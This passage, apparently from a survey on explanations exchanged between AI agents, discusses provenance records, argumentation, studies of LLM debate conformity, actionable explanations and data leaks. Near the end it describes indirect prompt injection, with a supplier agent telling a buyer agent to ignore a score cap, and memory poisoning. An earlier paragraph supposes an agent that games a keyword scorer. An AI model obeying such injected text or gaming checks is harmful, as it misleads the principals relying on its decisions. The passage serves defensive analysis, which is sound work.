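*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents that call LLMs. It adds types for the AI agent, each tool use, each model call, the prompt and the response. Each model also has its own entry, with details such as its name, provider and temperature (a setting that controls how much its outputs vary). For the buyer agent, the activity "scoring" could therefore link to the exact prompt that led to the score of 3.

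Developers mark the functions that serve as tools, and the software then records their inputs and outputs automatically.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of a part, a physics model predicts the effects of several control settings and a program scores them. An agent based on GPT-4o then chooses one, taking its earlier decisions into account. A mistake in layer 2 could therefore affect every layer above it. Souza and colleagues show how to answer five questions from the record:

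1. Which data led to a decision, back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, from which options, and with what reasoning?
3. What were the prompt and the response behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later steps?
5. Where did an error originate, and where did it spread?

The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the researchers used a workflow that imitates the planned one. They demonstrated the queries but didn't measure how often people or agents using them find the right cause.

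Provenance also cannot fully answer questions 4 and 5. Every decision uses the previous one, so a search for the effects of layer 2 returns all the later layers, even if the agent would have chosen the same settings anyway. These are only the layers that the error *could* have reached. Similarly, the reasoning in question 2 is only the model's own account.

### Attacking a premise

A provenance record lets the supplier agent look things up, but not object. *Argumentation* is a branch of AI that provides rules for objections. *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) uses its standard model, due to Phan Minh Dung, which consists of a set of arguments $\mathcal{A}$ and a relation $\mathcal{R}$ that specifies which argument attacks which. An argument $a$ is *acceptable* with respect to a set $S$ if $S$ defends it against every attack:

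$$\forall b\in\mathcal{A}:\ (b,a)\in\mathcal{R}\ \Rightarrow\ \exists c\in S:\ (c,b)\in\mathcal{R}$$

Suppose the buyer and supplier agents exchange these arguments:

| Argument | Made by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A. "The score is 3 because the offer contains no certificate." | Buyer agent | – |
| B. "The offer contains a scanned certificate." | Supplier agent | A |
| C. "Scanned certificates don't count under the call for bids." | Buyer agent | B |
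| D. "The call for bids contains no such rule." | Supplier agent | C |

After C, argument A is acceptable because C defeats B, A's only attacker. D then defeats C, which restores B, and B defeats A. The agents now know which premise they dispute, and either can settle it by reading the call for bids.

*Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (2021) applies this model to plans by treating a plan's explanation as an argument that the recipient challenges with a set of critical questions. An objection succeeds only if the planner's model of the world supports it, so the explanation is acceptable only if the plan is valid. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) similarly explains why an agent selected or rejected an action by tracing which premises survived.

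The agents needn't start with the same arguments. In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (2023), each agent has a private graph of arguments connected by attacks and supports. It contributes some of them to a shared exchange, learns the ones that others contribute and reassesses its position. The exchange ends when the agents agree or give up. They may not agree, because agents with different biases may give the same new argument different weight.

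Short explanations can mislead other agents by leaving premises unstated. *Using Enthymemes to Fill the Gap between Logical Argumentation and Revision* (2016) shows how *enthymemes*, arguments with unstated premises, can lead agents to make mistaken attacks on each other's arguments. For example, "No certificate found, so the score is 3" omits the cap on the score. A supplier agent might take the 3 for a judgement and argue that its other compliance documents deserve more credit, which would be pointless if the cap applies regardless of those documents.

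Argumentation also can't show whether the agents' arguments produced the score, even with more premises. It tests only whether the score was justified given those arguments, so the buyer agent could win the dispute with a good reason that it thought of afterwards.

### Is formal structure still necessary?

An LLM agent could follow the dispute about the certificate in ordinary prose. Calvanese and colleagues leave the choice of format open, mentioning formal languages and protocols as well as informal exchanges. Prose has an advantage when something unexpected happens, because an agent can report that "the search tool cannot read scans" even if nobody has defined a field for it.

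Structure is still useful for checking explanations. A simple program can confirm that a search result exists, that its value matches the explanation and that the scores add up to the total. The program's output doesn't depend on how well the explanation is written, whereas an LLM's assessment of the same claims in prose may depend partly on how convincing they sound.

Explainers can combine the two by attaching identifiers and values to each factual claim in a prose explanation. Whether this is worth doing depends on how easily LLM agents accept bad reasons from each other. Researchers have studied this tendency in *multi-agent debate*, where several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and answer again.

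### When other agents' reasons help

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave 4,900 multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: after reflecting alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The copies changed 37% of their answers after reflecting alone, so changes in the other two conditions can't all be attributed to the other copies' influence.

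| | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reflection alone | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Others' answers and reasons | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Reading reasons improved the agents' individual answers but not their majority vote. Compared with reflection, it made the vote right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, and it used 57% more tokens.

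Whether an agent benefits from its peers depends strongly on what they believe. When the researchers controlled the answers of four peers, accuracy was 5.6% if none of the four was right, 14.0% if one was, 61.2% if two were and 89.2% if three were. One correct peer therefore helped only a little. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also found that majority pressure makes agents less likely to correct errors independently, and that success depends on their ability to overturn a wrong consensus.

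The direction of the changes varies between experiments. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), more answers changed from correct to incorrect than the reverse. Hao and colleagues found at least as many corrections as new errors in all eight combinations of model and benchmark they tested, though most results were too uncertain to establish a difference. But among the answers GPT-4o changed only after seeing reasons, 146 became correct, 166 became incorrect and 175 changed from one incorrect answer to another.

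### When a fluent wrong reason spreads

To see what persuades an agent, Hao and colleagues presented the same wrong answers in four ways. In each case, the agent's own previous answer was supposedly correct and one peer disagreed. The table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer:

| The peer gives | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
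| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Specific wrong reasoning worked best on all three models. The researchers chose the 500 cases because GPT-4o seemed likely to make this mistake, so the rates would be lower in an ordinary debate. The specific reasoning was also about 100 tokens longer than the general text, which may account for some of the difference.

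In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of answers from the influence of reasons in messages between copies of smaller open-weight models. In Qwen3.5-9B, reasons accounted for 69% of the combined influence. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over an initial vote in two models, and the gain in the third was inconclusive. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model.

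This matters to an agent that treats agreement as evidence. If $\rho$ is the correlation between three agents' being right or wrong, their votes are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent votes. Three agents whose errors are unrelated count as three, and three that always succeed or fail together count as one. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. If three agents tell the finance agent that GreenBox has no certificate, it should therefore ask whether they searched separately or read the same message.

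The agents' accounts of why they changed their minds may also be unreliable. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents changed their answers, this immediate answer already matched the later one in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% after reflection. Much of the reasoning that followed may have justified a choice the agent had already made.

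General scepticism doesn't solve the problem. When Hao and colleagues told the agents most likely to follow others to think independently, they adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The agents lacked a way to tell good reasons from bad. A supplier agent has one if it can look up the search result, but an agent answering an exam question often doesn't.

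These experiments used GPT-4o, two other hosted models, and models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models. The agents also gave reasons for their answers to questions rather than explaining their past actions.

### Explanations that lead to action

Calvanese and colleagues' third challenge for explainability is how to make explanations *actionable*. Such an explanation indicates what the recipient could do to change the situation, preferably without involving anyone else. For the supplier agent, it might contain:

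- the action: send the certificate as a text document
- the condition: bidding is still open
- the expected effect: the total rises to 5.05, enough for acceptance
- the expiry: the advice no longer applies once the search tool can read scans

Without the condition, the agent might send the document after the deadline and expect a new decision, and without the expiry it might keep converting certificates for years. Calvanese and colleagues also ask when agents should generate explanations and when they should retire old ones. This timing matters more once other agents act on the explanations automatically.

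They also want the explainer to consider the recipient's intentions. An honest supplier agent would answer "we found no certificate" by sending the real one. An agent optimizing only for a higher score might write a document containing the words that the search tool looks for. A tester who measured the response only by the new score would count both as successes. The buyer can reduce the risk by confirming the certificate with its issuer and by leaving the search terms out of the explanation.

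### Leaks

Calvanese and colleagues warn that explanations can leak sensitive data. The risk is greater when the reader is software, which can ask far more questions than a person would. Suppose another buyer agent awards each contract to the cheapest bidder and truthfully answers questions such as "Would we have won at $1.2 million?" If a supplier agent knows that the winning bid was between $1.0 million and $1.4 million, it can halve the range with each question. Nine answers would reveal the price to within $1,000, although none of them states it. Disclosure rules therefore have to cover the whole series of answers, not just each one.

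Provenance records can leak confidential information more directly. GreenBox would learn from the PROV example above that a rival's bid exists. A PROV-AGENT-style record contains entire prompts and responses, so anyone with full access could read every confidential document the agent put into a prompt. The company can give suppliers a reduced record and let an auditor see the full one, but suppliers then can't check the missing parts themselves.

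### Hostile instructions

Text from another agent can also contain instructions. In *prompt injection*, an attacker writes text that an LLM treats as a command. In the *indirect* form, which Calvanese and colleagues describe as an open problem, the instructions are inside a document that the agent has to process. For example, a supplier agent could explain a missing certificate and add that the buyer agent should ignore the cap and award a 10.

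The damage can last if the buyer agent stores what it reads. A hostile supplier might falsely explain that a rival's certificates are usually forged, and the agent might save this claim to memory and use it in later runs.

Calvanese and colleagues suggest filters for incoming and outgoing text, and designs that restrict an agent to predefined operations. In one such design, *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent decides on its steps before it reads untrusted text, so the text can't add a new step. The text could still change the content of a planned step, such as the score.

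Structured fields also help, because software can reject anything but a number from 0 to 10 in a score field, so an attacker can't put a command there. But a false number would still pass, and so would a false reason in a text field. An attacker may not need a command, since plausible but wrong reasoning often changed an agent's answer in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

Actionable explanations make this harder because they are meant to influence what the recipient does. "Send your certificate as a text document" and "Send your price list for all customers" have the same form, so a filter that blocked every request would also block the useful one. The supplier agent should treat both as proposals and check them against its own frame, which might let it send certificates to any buyer but require a person's approval before it sends prices.
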